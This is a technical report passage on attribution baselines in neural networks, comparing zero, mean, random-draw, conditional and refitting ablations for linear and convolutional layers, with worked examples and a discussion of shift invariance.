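# Removing an input from a linear or convolutional layer: when zero is the right baseline for attribution

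## What it means to remove an input from a layer

Attribution, in machine learning, is the task of dividing a model's output among its inputs. When a network labels a photograph, for instance, an attribution method assigns each pixel a number for how far it raised or lowered the label's score. Researchers call the inputs features, and a feature can be anything that a model takes in as a number, such as a pixel or a patient's age. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), describes the result as a list with one entry per feature, which distributes the credit or blame for a single prediction.

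Developers can use attribution to debug a network, and doctors can use it to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, 2017). Attribution also applies to a network's internal units, since each is an input to the layers after it. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats attribution to features and attribution to a model's internal components as versions of one problem.

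A common way to attribute an output to an input is to compare the output with and without that input. Sundararajan and colleagues trace this to how people assign blame, since someone who blames a fire on a faulty heater is thinking of what would have happened without the heater. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, found that 26 existing explanation methods rest on removing features. The simplest of them take the output with every feature present and subtract the output with one feature removed. The difference is that feature's score, which this report calls a with-and-without attribution.

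The difficulty is in the word "removed". It is easiest to see in a single layer, where the whole calculation fits on one line.

### The linear layer

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, which usually goes on to the next layer. A linear layer computes each new number as a weighted sum:

y = b + W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + Wₙxₙ

The numbers x₁ to xₙ are the inputs. Each W is a weight, which sets how strongly and in which direction its input moves the result. The layer adds the bias, b, whatever the inputs are. Training sets the weights and the bias, which stay fixed when the network is in use.

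The computed number y is the child, and the inputs in its sum are its parents. These terms come from causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from each parent to its child. A child may be a single unit, as here, or a tensor, an array of numbers that a layer computes together.

Take a child with three parents and a bias of 1:

| Parent | Value (x) | Weight (W) | Term (Wx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 8 |
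| Second | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Third | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |

The three terms add up to 8, and the bias of 1, which belongs to no parent, brings the child to 9. The second parent has the largest absolute weight, but the first contributes far more to this result because a contribution depends on the value as well as the weight. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners regularly debug a linear model's predictions by inspecting the products of its coefficients and feature values.

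A real layer has many outputs, each with its own row of weights and its own bias. The example in *Linear*, PyTorch's documentation page for this layer, has 20 inputs and 30 outputs, and therefore 600 weights and 30 biases. PyTorch includes the biases by default. Mathematicians would call a sum with a bias affine and reserve "linear" for a sum without one, but as *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024) points out, practitioners often use "linear layer" for both. This report does the same.

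### Convolutions and activation functions

Networks that process images commonly use convolutional layers. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes the basic operation as sliding a window over an array. The window holds a filter, which is a small array of weights. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the input under it and adds up the products.

Suppose a one-dimensional convolutional layer has inputs 3, 5 and 4, filter weights 2 and −1, and a bias of 1. Its first output is 1 + 2·3 − 1·5 = 2, and its second, one step along, is 1 + 2·5 − 1·4 = 7. Both outputs use the same weights and bias, but the input 5 contributes −5 to the first and 10 to the second, so its score depends on which output is being explained.

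An ordinary linear layer could do the same computation with the weights 2, −1 and 0 for the first child and 0, 2 and −1 for the second. The zeros stand for connections that the convolution does not have. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) likewise treats a zero weight as a sign that the connection does not exist. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) give a larger example in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*. A 3×3 filter fits on a 4×4 input in four positions, which gives a matrix with four rows and sixteen columns. Every row contains the same nine weights, shifted, and seven zeros. A convolution is therefore a linear layer with many absent connections and a few repeated weights, so whatever holds for one child of a linear layer also holds for one child of a convolution.

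After a layer has added up its terms, most networks apply a fixed function, called an activation function, to each resulting number separately. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows the ones in common use. The logistic function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. These functions make a deep network more than a linear model, since two linear layers with nothing between them amount to a single linear layer.

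Descriptions of networks often treat the weighted sum, the bias and the activation function as one "layer". In the formula above, y is the sum before any activation function is applied. This distinction matters when removing an input, because an activation function does not add up separate contributions.

### Three meanings of "kernel"

The word "kernel" has at least three senses in this literature. Dumoulin and Visin use it for the small array of weights in a convolution, as many programmers do. In linear algebra, the kernel of a matrix is the set of inputs the matrix maps to zero. For example, the weights 2 and −1 map the inputs 1 and 2 to 2·1 − 1·2 = 0, so that pair of inputs is in the kernel of those weights.

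In the remaining sense, which comes from probability theory and causal modelling, a kernel is a conditional distribution that gives the probability of each value of a child variable, given the values of its parents. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) uses the name "Markov kernels" for the conditional densities of the variables in a causal graph, each given its parents. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) defines a kernel more generally as a function that assigns to every input value a probability measure over the possible outputs, subject to a technical condition that keeps the probabilities well defined.

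From here on, "kernel" means the fixed rule that gives a child's value, or its probability distribution, from its parents' values. We call the weights of a convolution a "filter" and the set of inputs that a matrix maps to zero its "null space."

A linear layer is deterministic, so a child's kernel is its formula with the numbers filled in. For the child in the table, it is y = 1 + 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃. Changing the first parent from 4 to 0 changes only the kernel's input, while changing the first weight from 2 to 0 changes the kernel itself. Both changes happen to bring this child to 1, which is one reason they are easy to confuse.

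### Why "without" needs a stand-in value

We cannot find out what a layer would compute without an input by leaving that input out and running the layer again, because the calculation requires a value for every input. A layer with 20 inputs multiplies each row of 20 weights by 20 numbers, and the software reports an error if it receives only 19. Leaving the seventh position blank does not work either, because the term W₇x₇ has no value until x₇ has one.

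*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) contrasts this with cooperative game theory, which several attribution methods draw on. A cooperative game has a value for every group of players, so the result of leaving one player out is always defined, but a trained network has outputs only for complete inputs. Covert and colleagues make the same observation about machine-learning models in general. A researcher can train a second network without the input, as some methods do, but its weights will generally differ, so its output is evidence about a different model.

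Ablation means replacing an input, or a value inside the network, so that its information no longer reaches the child. The replacement value is the baseline. Many papers use "baseline" for a whole reference input, such as an entirely black image, but a researcher who ablates one input at a time uses only the entry for that input.

According to Covert and colleagues, removing a feature blocks its information if and only if the output after removal is the same whatever value the feature had. Some popular techniques fail this condition. For example, blurring a region of a photograph fails because the blurred region still depends on the original pixels.

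Any constant meets the condition because it completely hides the parent's actual value, but the score depends on which constant is used. In the table, the first parent has the value 4 and the child has the value 9. With a baseline of 0, the child falls to 1 and the parent's score is 8. With a baseline of 1, the child falls to 3 and the score is 6. If the baseline is 4, perhaps because that is the input's average value in some dataset, the child doesn't change and the score is 0. In general, the score is W(x − r), where W is the weight, x is the parent's value and r is the baseline. The bias and the other terms cancel when one output is subtracted from the other.

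A score of this kind therefore always depends on a choice of baseline, even when nobody made that choice deliberately. Captum's *Feature Ablation*, the documentation of a tool in an attribution library, describes the same procedure of replacing each feature with a baseline and computing the difference in output. If the user supplies no baseline, the tool uses zero. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of tests for attribution methods, also defaults to zero because people typically consider it neutral. Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the population mean, a sample from the training data and a blurred copy of the image.

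Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The baseline is one of several choices behind such disagreements, and many users never see it.

### Zero as a neutral value

In arithmetic, the neutral element of an operation is the value that gives the same result as leaving the operand out. Which number is neutral depends on the operation. For addition it is 0, since replacing the 2 in 5 + 3 + 2 with 0 gives 8, the same as removing it. For multiplication it is 1, since replacing the 2 in 5 × 3 × 2 with 1 gives 15, the same as removing it, whereas replacing it with 0 makes the whole product 0.

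A linear layer multiplies each parent by a weight and then adds the products and a bias. If a parent is zero, its product is zero whatever the weight is, so the sum contains only the other terms and the bias. The arithmetical case for using zero as the baseline is that no other value removes a parent's contribution for every weight.

This arithmetic covers only one sum, however, and zero can still be a meaningful value in the model as a whole. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a medical model with blood sugar among its features. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, so a model that has correctly learned the danger of low blood sugar can't be expected to treat a zero as a missing measurement. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, observe that many attribution methods assume ablation is neutral,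 but that the replaced values can push a model's predictions systematically in one direction. Both cases involve whole models. For a single linear layer, the narrower question is whether setting an input to zero gives the output the layer would have had without that input.

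## Choosing what "without the parent" stands for

Whether zero gives the output that a layer would have had without a parent depends on what "without" means. It could mean that the parent's connection to the child is cut or that the parent's value is unknown, and the child's output will usually differ between the two cases. Five such counterfactuals appear in research on attribution and causality, and an example of a child with two parents is enough to distinguish them.

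### Five counterfactuals for one child

Suppose the child's kernel is y = 1 + 2x₁ + 3x₂. If x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1, the child's value is 1 + 8 + 3 = 12. Over the whole dataset, x₁ averages 3 and x₂ averages 0. The parents are related, and among inputs with the same x₂, x₁ averages 3 + 0.5x₂, which is 3.5 when x₂ = 1. The table shows the child's value and the score of x₁ under each counterfactual.

| What happens to x₁ | Rule for the child without x₁ | Child at x₂ = 1 | Score of x₁ |
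|---|---|---|---|
| Someone cuts its connection | 1 + 3x₂ | 4 | 8 |
| It takes its average value | 7 + 3x₂ | 10 | 2 |
| It takes an independent random draw | 7 + 3x₂ on average | 10 on average | 2 on average |
| It is unknown, and x₂ serves to infer it | 7 + 4x₂ | 11 | 1 |
| Someone refits the model without it | 7 + 4x₂ | 11 | 1 |

Structural deletion cuts the connection, which removes the term 2x₁ and leaves everything else unchanged. The score is 8, the value of the whole term. Setting x₁ to 0 gives the same result. An engineer who plans to prune that weight can use this score to see how far the child's value will move. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists three removal methods that set features to zero: Occlusion, RISE and CXPlain.

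Setting x₁ to its average value of 3 leaves a term of 6 in the sum. The score of 2 is the difference between this x₁ and the average, multiplied by the weight. A parent that was 3 for every input would always score 0, even though it added 6 to every output. That is reasonable for finding out what sets this input apart from the others, but not for finding out how much the connection adds.

A random draw replaces x₁ with a value from the dataset, chosen independently of x₂. If the values 2, 3 and 4 were equally likely, the child would come to 8, 10 or 12 and the score would be 4, 2 or 0. The average score is 2, the same as when x₁ is replaced with its average value, because the child is linear. Each draw r gives the output 1 + 2r + 3x₂, so averaging the outputs gives the same result as replacing r with its average, 3. This would not hold for a child that contained x₁², because the square of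 the average draw is 9 but the average of the squares 4, 9 and 16 is about 9.7. Even for a linear child, the two methods agree only on average, since a single draw here can give a score of 0 or 4.

If x₁ is unknown but x₂ is known, the best guess for x₁ is 3.5, its average among inputs with x₂ = 1, and the child is 1 + 7 + 3 = 11. The score is only 1 because x₂ already predicts part of the amount by which x₁ exceeds its usual value. Researchers call this conditional removal. In general, it averages the child's output over the missing parent's possible values, given the other parents. For a linear child, replacing the missing parent with the average of those values gives the same result.

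Refitting discards the kernel and trains a new model to predict y from x₂ alone. With enough data, least squares gives y = 7 + 4x₂. The weight on x₂ rises from 3 to 4 because x₂ now also accounts for part of the effect of x₁, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. The new model happens to match conditional removal here, since putting the guess 3 + 0.5x₂ into the old kernel also gives 7 + 4x₂. If the average of x₁ rose with the square of x₂ instead, a linear model could not reproduce the guess and the two scores would differ. Leave-one-covariate-out, which retrains a model without one of its features, is a refitting method.

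These differences can change which parent looks more important. The other parent, x₂, has a term of 3 and an average of 0, so it scores 3 whether the replacement is zero or the average. With zero, x₁ ranks higher, by 8 to 3, but x₂ ranks higher with the average, by 3 to 2. Both rankings are correct, but the scores behind them divide up different totals. The scores with zero add up to 11, the difference between the child's value of 12 and its bias of 1. The scores with the average add up to 5, the difference between the child's value and its average value of 7.

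### A test for the "without" value

The counterfactuals differ in whether they keep the child's kernel and in whether the replacement for x₁ depends on x₂. This report calls a with-and-without score *kernel-consistent* if it meets two conditions:

1. The child's unchanged kernel computes the "without" value.
2. The replacement does not depend on the values of the other parents.

The term has no settled meaning in the literature, and this definition is the report's own. It assumes that the replacement is an ablation. Halving x₁, for example, would meet both conditions without removing anything. The tabular version of LIME, a popular explanation method, is a less obvious case. It replaces a feature with a random value that must differ from the original. Covert and colleagues argue that this, like blurring a photograph, does not fully remove the feature.

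Causal modellers ordinarily keep the kernel. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal network so that an outside intervention on a child's parents leaves the rule for the child unchanged. If the rule changed along with the input, we couldn't tell which had changed the output.

The second condition keeps relations between the parents out of the score. Under conditional removal, the score of x₁ in the example is 2(x₁ − 3 − 0.5x₂). Suppose x₁ stays at 4 while x₂ rises from 1 to 3. The guess for x₁ rises from 3.5 to 4.5, so its score falls from 1 to −1. x₁ now counts as lowering the output instead of raising it, although neither its value nor its weight has changed. With zero or the average as the replacement, the score of x₁ would be the same for every x₂.

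Replacing x₁ with its average or with an independent draw is therefore kernel-consistent. Cutting the connection is too, since feeding zero to the unchanged kernel produces the same output. Conditional removal isn't kernel-consistent because its replacement for x₁ depends on x₂, and neither is refitting, because it changes the kernel.

In a borderline case, the replacement comes from a second input that resembles the one under study. Researchers who ablate parts of language models often take replacements from such pairs, for instance two sentences that differ in one name. For a single pair, the replacement is just a number, and the kernel stays the same. But the average score depends on how the researcher chooses the partner. If the partner of an input with x₂ = 1 always comes from other inputs with x₂ close to 1, the replacements will average about 3.5 and the average score will be about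 1, as with conditional removal. If the partner comes from anywhere in the dataset, the average score will be 2. If a different x₂ would have led to a different partner, the score is not kernel-consistent, even though each single calculation looks like an ordinary substitution.

A counterfactual that fails the test may still be the right one for some purposes. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues describe three trains, A, B and C, where a delay to A delays B and a delay to B delays C. To find what B itself contributed, they imagine that B had only passed on the delay it inherited from A, rather than that it had run on time, so the replacement for B's delay depends on A's. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a network's inputs. In the numerical example, if x₂ were a cause of x₁, this reasoning would replace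 4 with 3.5, the value x₁ would have if it added nothing unusual to what it inherits. The score would be 1, as under conditional removal. If x₁ were instead the cause of x₂, 3.5 would still be the best guess for an unknown x₁, but x₁ would have inherited nothing from x₂.

### Which replacements are neutral

Zero and the average are both kernel-consistent, yet they give scores of 8 and 2. To see which replacements reproduce structural deletion, write the child as

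y = b + Wᵢxᵢ + R

where xᵢ is the parent to be removed and R is the sum of all the other parents' terms. Structural deletion leaves b + R. Replacing xᵢ with some value r leaves b + Wᵢr + R. The difference between them is Wᵢr, so they are equal exactly when Wᵢr = 0.

Zero satisfies this equation whatever the weight. Because R has cancelled out, a replacement that reproduces structural deletion for one setting of the other parents reproduces it for every setting.

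For a parent that is a single number with a non-zero weight, zero is the only solution. If the parent is a group of numbers, such as the three colour values of a pixel, other solutions may exist. Take a parent made up of two numbers, with weights 1 and −1. If its value is (5, 2), it contributes 5 − 2 = 3 to the child. Any pair (c, c), such as (7, 7), contributes c − c = 0. These pairs make up the null space of the weights, and any of them removes the parent's contribution just as (0, 0) does.

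However, they do so only for these weights. If the same parent also feeds a second child with weights 1 and 1, the value (7, 7) adds 14 to that child, so only (0, 0) is neutral for both. In general, when a parent made up of d numbers feeds m children, its null space has at least d − m dimensions. Nonzero neutral values must therefore exist if d is greater than m. Otherwise, they exist only if the weight vectors for the parent's d numbers are linearly dependent. Zero is neutral whatever the weights are, so a researcher can use it without inspecting them.

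Replacing the parent with its average rather than zero leaves Wᵢ times the average in the sum. In the numerical example, this has the same effect as cutting the connection and raising the bias from 1 to 7. The two replacements give the same result when the parent's average is 0, so the difference between them depends on where zero lies on the parent's scale.

Kernel-consistency is thus necessary but not sufficient for reproducing structural deletion. It is not sufficient because the average also passes the test but corresponds to a different question. For a single-number parent with a non-zero weight, it is necessary because the unchanged kernel gives the right output only if the replacement is always 0, so the replacement cannot vary with the other parents. A refitted kernel can also match the deleted one, but only on particular datasets. There is a harmless exception when the parent is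 a group of numbers, because the replacement can then vary with the other parents within the null space without changing the child's value.

The idea of a neutral value for a cause is older than most of this literature. In *A New Look at Causal Independence*, which dates from the mid-1990s, Heckerman and Breese (2013) wanted to make it easier to build causal networks in which one effect has many causes. Fully describing an effect with n yes-or-no causes takes 2ⁿ probabilities, one for each combination. They studied cases in which the causes contribute separately, so a modeller can describe each cause alone and then combine the contributions.

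To do this they give every cause a "distinguished state". This is usually the "off" state, in which the cause has no bearing on the effect, but they do not require it to be. A cause in its distinguished state contributes a fixed value, e₀. Combining e₀ with any other result leaves that result unchanged, so e₀ is the neutral element of the combining operation. One example comes from their experience with hardware troubleshooting. If a device fails whenever any one of its components fails, a working component is neutral, because whether the device fails then depends entirely on the others.

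Heckerman and Breese include the linear model as a special case, with addition as the combining operation and e₀ equal to the constant at the front of the sum. The neutral element of addition is 0, so this works only if the constant is 0 or something else carries it. An extra "leak" cause that is always on, which they use when e₀ is uncertain, could carry it. If we treat the bias as a leak cause, the distinguished state of every parent with a non-zero weight is 0, and their account agrees with structural deletion. However, a modeller building a causal network can start from a state that means "absent" and design the rule around it, whereas a trained layer's rule is already fixed, so its neutral value may not mean "absent" in any other sense.

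### Cutting an edge and ignoring it

The best-known argument for an independent draw comes from *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013), which proposes a way to measure the strength of a single arrow in a causal graph. Janzing and colleagues think of the arrow as a wire between two devices and imagine cutting it. The child still needs an input, so they feed it random values with the same distribution as the parent, but independent of everything else in the graph. The strength of the arrow is the relative entropy between the original joint distribution of the variables and the distribution after the cut, which measures how far apart the two are.

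"Cutting" in this sense means the random draw, not structural deletion. In the numerical example, the random draw would leave the child at 10 on average, whereas dropping the term leaves it at 4.

Their first reason for this choice is that a person at the wire could observe only the parent's own distribution. Somebody who fed in values to suit the other parents would need access to those parents too. In practice, the procedure shuffles the parent's recorded values among the rows of the dataset and recomputes the child from its unchanged rule.

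Janzing and colleagues distinguish cutting an edge from ignoring it. Ignoring the edge from x₁ means describing the child using only its remaining parents, with x₁ averaged over its distribution given those parents. This is conditional removal, and their main objection is that it can miss an edge's influence when parents carry the same information. Suppose x₂ is a fair coin toss recorded as 0 or 1, x₁ is an exact copy of it, and the child outputs 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The child always outputs 0. Ignoring the edge from x₁ changes nothing, because x₂ determines x₁. But cutting the edge and feeding in an independent coin toss makes the child output 1 half the time. Their measure gives the edge a strength of one bit, while the measure based on ignoring it gives zero.

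The same thing happens in a linear child. If x₁ were always exactly 3 + 0.5x₂, the guess for x₁ would always be right, so conditional removal would give x₁ a score of 0 for every input, no matter how large the weight on x₁ was.

Janzing and colleagues also give the example of a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are more likely to ask for it. Cutting the edge from vaccination to infection corresponds to giving out the same number of doses at random. Ignoring the edge corresponds to using the observed infection rate for each age group, with the old still vaccinated more often than the young. The two approaches can lead to quite different conclusions about what the vaccine does.

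They prove that the strength from cutting equals the strength from ignoring plus a quantity that is never negative and is zero when the parents are independent. Similarly, if x₁ and x₂ were unrelated in the numerical example, the best guess for x₁ would be 3 for every x₂, and conditional removal would give a score of 2, as the average and the random draw do.

When several edges lead into one child, each open end receives its own independent draw. In the coin-toss example, cutting both edges and feeding in matching pairs from the data would leave the child outputting 0, as it did before the cut. For a linear child, independent draws and matching pairs give the same average output, because the terms average separately.

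The operation of cutting carries over to a linear layer, but the measure of strength does not. A layer computes its output without noise, which makes the measure infinite for parents that vary continuously. Janzing and colleagues find the same in a linear time series as the noise shrinks to zero. The measure is also zero for a parent that never varies, since every draw returns the same value, even though structural deletion of that parent can change the child a lot. Janzing and colleagues write that the right way to quantify influence may depend strongly on the purpose.

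They assume that the rule for a child is known even for combinations of parents that never occur, while acknowledging that nobody could learn this from observation alone. The assumption is easier to accept for a network than for nature, because a layer's rule is a formula that anyone can evaluate at any input. Even an odd combination of parents therefore has a definite output, though that output may not have a sensible effect on later layers.

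### The case for conditional removal

Covert and colleagues prefer the option that Janzing and colleagues reject, because they start from a model's purpose. In their account, a trained model estimates something about the world, such as the probability that a patient has a disease, given all of the patient's features. If some features are missing, the model should estimate the same probability given the remaining features. The laws of probability connect these two estimates, which limits the values that a method for removing features should produce.

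They prove that, for a given distribution of the features, only one way of removing features obeys those laws. It averages the model's output over the missing features, using their distribution conditional on the remaining features. The proof covers models that estimate probabilities or an expected value.

Other methods would obey the same laws only if the data had a different distribution. Replacing features with fixed values, such as zero, would be consistent if the features always had those values. Drawing each feature separately would be consistent if all the features were independent. Covert and colleagues consider the true distribution the natural choice, and it leads to conditional removal. They claim only that consistency makes a model's estimates compatible with a particular distribution, not that it makes them correct.

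The argument is persuasive for a model whose output people read as a probability. It is less persuasive for a child inside a network, because training does not usually require a single hidden unit to estimate any particular quantity. If we still treat the child's own value as the thing to estimate, conditional removal gives the best estimate from x₂ alone. That estimate depends partly on the dataset, and it would change if x₁ and x₂ became less closely related, even if every weight in the layer stayed the same. With zero as the baseline, the score depends only on the parent's value and its weight.

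Conditional removal is also difficult because the true conditional distribution is not available in practice. Covert and colleagues note that searching the dataset for rows with matching features works badly when there are many features or they are continuous. Researchers therefore approximate the distribution. Some train a generative model to fill in plausible values, and others train a second model to imitate the original model when features are missing.

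Substituting the average is a rougher approximation. Covert and colleagues, following earlier work by Lundberg and Lee, show that it equals conditional removal if the features are independent and the model is linear. They add that both assumptions rarely hold for the complex models people want to explain. A single linear layer is linear by definition, though, so any error comes from dependence between the parents. In the numerical example, the error is the difference between 10 and 11.

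Zero can also approximate conditional removal if the model is trained for it. INVASE replaces features with zeros during training, so the model learns to treat a zero as a missing value and adjust its prediction. A single linear child cannot make that adjustment. It needs the rule 1 + 2x₁ + 3x₂ to give the right output when x₁ is present, but setting x₁ to zero in this rule gives 1 + 3x₂ instead of the 7 + 4x₂ that conditional removal requires. A model needs some non-linear part to give the right output in both cases.

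Covert and colleagues acknowledge that removing one feature at a time can give a group of correlated features scores near zero, even when the group as a whole is important. This is the same problem as with copied parents, and it is one of their arguments for Shapley values, which average over the removal of many different groups.

A recent study of the brain shows how much the distinction can matter. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Lynn (2025) modelled recorded neurons as logistic units, which pass a weighted sum of their inputs through the logistic function. In a recording of 1,485 neurons from the mouse hippocampus, the median neuron needed 214 inputs, and the models explained more than 90% of a typical neuron's variability. Lynn then ablated inputs without refitting the weights, by averaging each unit's output over the possible states of the removed inputs, given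 the states of the remaining ones. On average, the units could lose nearly 90% of their inputs before the information flowing from inputs to output dropped sharply.

Lynn concludes that the inferred network is highly redundant and robust. The redundancy follows from this procedure, because the remaining inputs must predict the missing ones well enough to make up for them. But the result does not show what a unit would do if someone cut nine in ten of its connections. Its weighted sum would lose all of those terms at once, with no compensating change in the kernel.

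## Where zero lies: shifts, biases and neutral predictions

Setting a parent to zero removes its term from a linear layer, whatever its weight. But what zero represents depends on the chosen scale. Zero degrees Celsius and zero degrees Fahrenheit are different temperatures, and a black pixel can have the value 0 in one dataset and −1 in another.

Take the child y = 1 + 2x₁ + 3x₂ again, with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1. Suppose an engineer centres the first input by subtracting its average, 3, and calls the result u. Since x₁ = u + 3, the rule becomes

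y = 1 + 2(u + 3) + 3x₂ = 7 + 2u + 3x₂

The value 4 is now recorded as 1, and the child is still 7 + 2 + 3 = 12. The two rules give the same output for every case in the dataset. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the child to 4, but setting u to 0 lowers it only to 10, so zero ablation gives the same parent a score of 8 in one encoding and 2 in the other.

### How a shift moves the score

In general, adding a constant m to every value of parent xᵢ changes the parent's term from Wᵢxᵢ to Wᵢ(xᵢ + m). Its score under zero ablation rises by Wᵢm, so the bias must fall from b to b − Wᵢm to keep the output the same. In the example, m is −3 and the weight is 2, so the score falls by 6 and the bias rises by 6.

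Each feature of centred data has a mean of 0, so zero ablation is the same as mean ablation. Many datasets are standardised before they reach a network, with each feature rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* that the usual baseline of zeros is then the same as a baseline of means.

*OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that take whole physical fields as input, compares a zero baseline with each field's average. The two baselines are nearly the same when that average is close to zero. Unlike an average over a dataset, a single field's average depends on the other points in that field, so it isn't kernel-consistent.

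Changing only the size of the unit doesn't affect an input's score. If an input goes from metres to centimetres, its values grow a hundredfold, its weight shrinks a hundredfold and their product stays the same. Temperature is different because Celsius and Fahrenheit also have different zero points. The Celsius rule 5 + 0.9C becomes −11 + 0.5F in Fahrenheit. At 20°C, or 68°F, both give 23, but temperature's score is 18 in Celsius and 34 in Fahrenheit.

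A shift can also reverse the sign of a score. If x₁ were 2 in the earlier example, it would score 4 against zero and −2 against the average. The sign reverses whenever the input's value lies between the two baselines. According to Sarpong and Commey, earlier work found that choosing between zero and the mean as the baseline can change the sign of most features' scores for a single prediction.

### A test with shifted images

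Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) based a test on this arithmetic in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Then they made a second network for the same images with values from −1 to 0. They kept the weights and corrected only the first layer's biases, so that both networks gave the same output for every image. Both were 98.3% accurate.

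They argued that a reliable method should explain the two networks identically, which they called input invariance. The raw gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each pixel, passed because it depends on weights that the two networks share. Multiplying the gradient by the input failed. For a linear child, that product is Wx, the score from zero ablation. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a baseline and the input, failed with a baseline of zeros. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output's score back through the network layer by layer, also failed.

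The failures follow from the pixel values. MNIST digits are light strokes on a black background. When pixel values range from 0 to 1, the background is 0, so multiplying by the input gives it no credit. When they range from −1 to 0, the brightest parts of the strokes are 0 instead, and the background can receive credit.

Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was a black image, which Kindermans and colleagues defined as the lowest pixel value in the dataset, because that value moved from 0 to −1 with the rest of the data. It failed when they added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, because a uniform image at the lowest value no longer matched the original black. They also designed a shift that made gradient times input produce a hand-drawn cat. The digit was still visible and the prediction was unchanged, but the cat appeared in the explanations from every baseline method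 they tested except PatternAttribution. PatternAttribution derives its reference point from how the inputs vary together, and adding a constant does not change that.

Kindermans and colleagues acknowledged that many of the methods would have passed if the data had first been normalised to undo the shift. They did not consider this a general solution, because other transformations could still cause problems.

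One answer to the test comes from a result that predates it. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved that a family of attribution methods gives the same scores after a shift or a change of unit, provided that the baseline is changed in the same way as the input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states the property for a conversion between Fahrenheit and Celsius. In the temperature example, a baseline of 10°C gives a score of 0.9 × (20 − 10) = 9. The same baseline in Fahrenheit is 50°F, and the score is 0.5 × (68 − 50) = 9. On this view, the methods that failed the test should have given different explanations for the two networks, because they compared each digit with a black image in one and a white image in the other.

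This reply is correct, but the researcher must still choose the temperature or the image. It justifies methods with a stated baseline, but not using zero without asking what it represents. Sarpong and Commey similarly regard dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour. They consider it a failure only when a researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the resulting scores as the only possible ones.

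*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya et al., 2019) replaces a fixed reference with the average output over all the values that an input might take. By default, it assumes that every value between the input's lowest and highest is equally likely. When the output is linear in the input, this is the same as using the midpoint of the range as the baseline. Shifting the input moves the midpoint by the same amount, so the score doesn't change, but the midpoint is sensitive to outliers. If x₁ has a weight of 2 and ranges from 2 to 4, its score at x₁ = 4 is 2. A single outlier of 10 would move the midpoint from 3 to 6 and the score from 2 to −4.

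### The split between a term and the bias

The deeper difficulty is that a child's input-output function does not determine how much of the output belongs to a parent and how much belongs to the bias. For any constant c,

1 + 2x₁ = (1 + 2c) + 2(x₁ − c)

Every choice of c gives the same outputs. From the layer's outputs alone, you could learn that raising x₁ from 3 to 4 adds 2 to the child, but not whether x₁ contributes 8 and the bias 1, or x₁ contributes 2 and the bias 7. The function determines only the effect of changing the parent from one value to another, so a score for a single value needs a second value to compare it with.

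*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) traces the dispute over input invariance to the same source. It is reasonable to want scores that fully account for the output, and also to want the explanation of a linear model to depend only on the model, not the particular input. No method can satisfy both demands with one number per input, because those numbers cannot represent both the weights and the bias. The paper proposes reporting the biases separately. This shows how the output is divided between inputs and biases, although shifting the inputs still changes that division.

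The problem also arises inside a network, where nobody chooses the encoding. Suppose a hidden unit computes h = 2 + z from an input z, and the next layer computes y = 1 + 3h. If z = 1, then h = 3 and y = 10, and zero ablation gives h a score of 9. A second network computes h = z and y = 7 + 3h. Its output matches the first network's for every z, but at z = 1 its hidden unit gets a score of only 3. Training could have produced either network. The scores therefore violate implementation invariance, the principle from Sundararajan and colleagues that networks with identical outputs should receive identical attributions.

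This matters less to an engineer who wants to prune a connection, because the engineer's network has particular weights and biases, which already contain a split. Deleting the connection from x₁ leaves 4 in the original layer and 10 in the centred one, and zero ablation predicts both results correctly. However, the score describes the stored network rather than the function it computes.

### When zero has a meaning of its own

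One defense of zero is that some zeros are not arbitrary. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) compare the baseline to the stationary road against which people measure a car's speed. They argue that people describe a picture by comparing it with a completely black image, and that a model also works from pixel values whose implicit reference is 0.

The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Black means an absence of light, whatever number represents it. But the number 0 has no special role in a network, since Kindermans and colleagues' second network gave the same predictions with black recorded as −1. If a program has centred the pixels, zero may not represent black.

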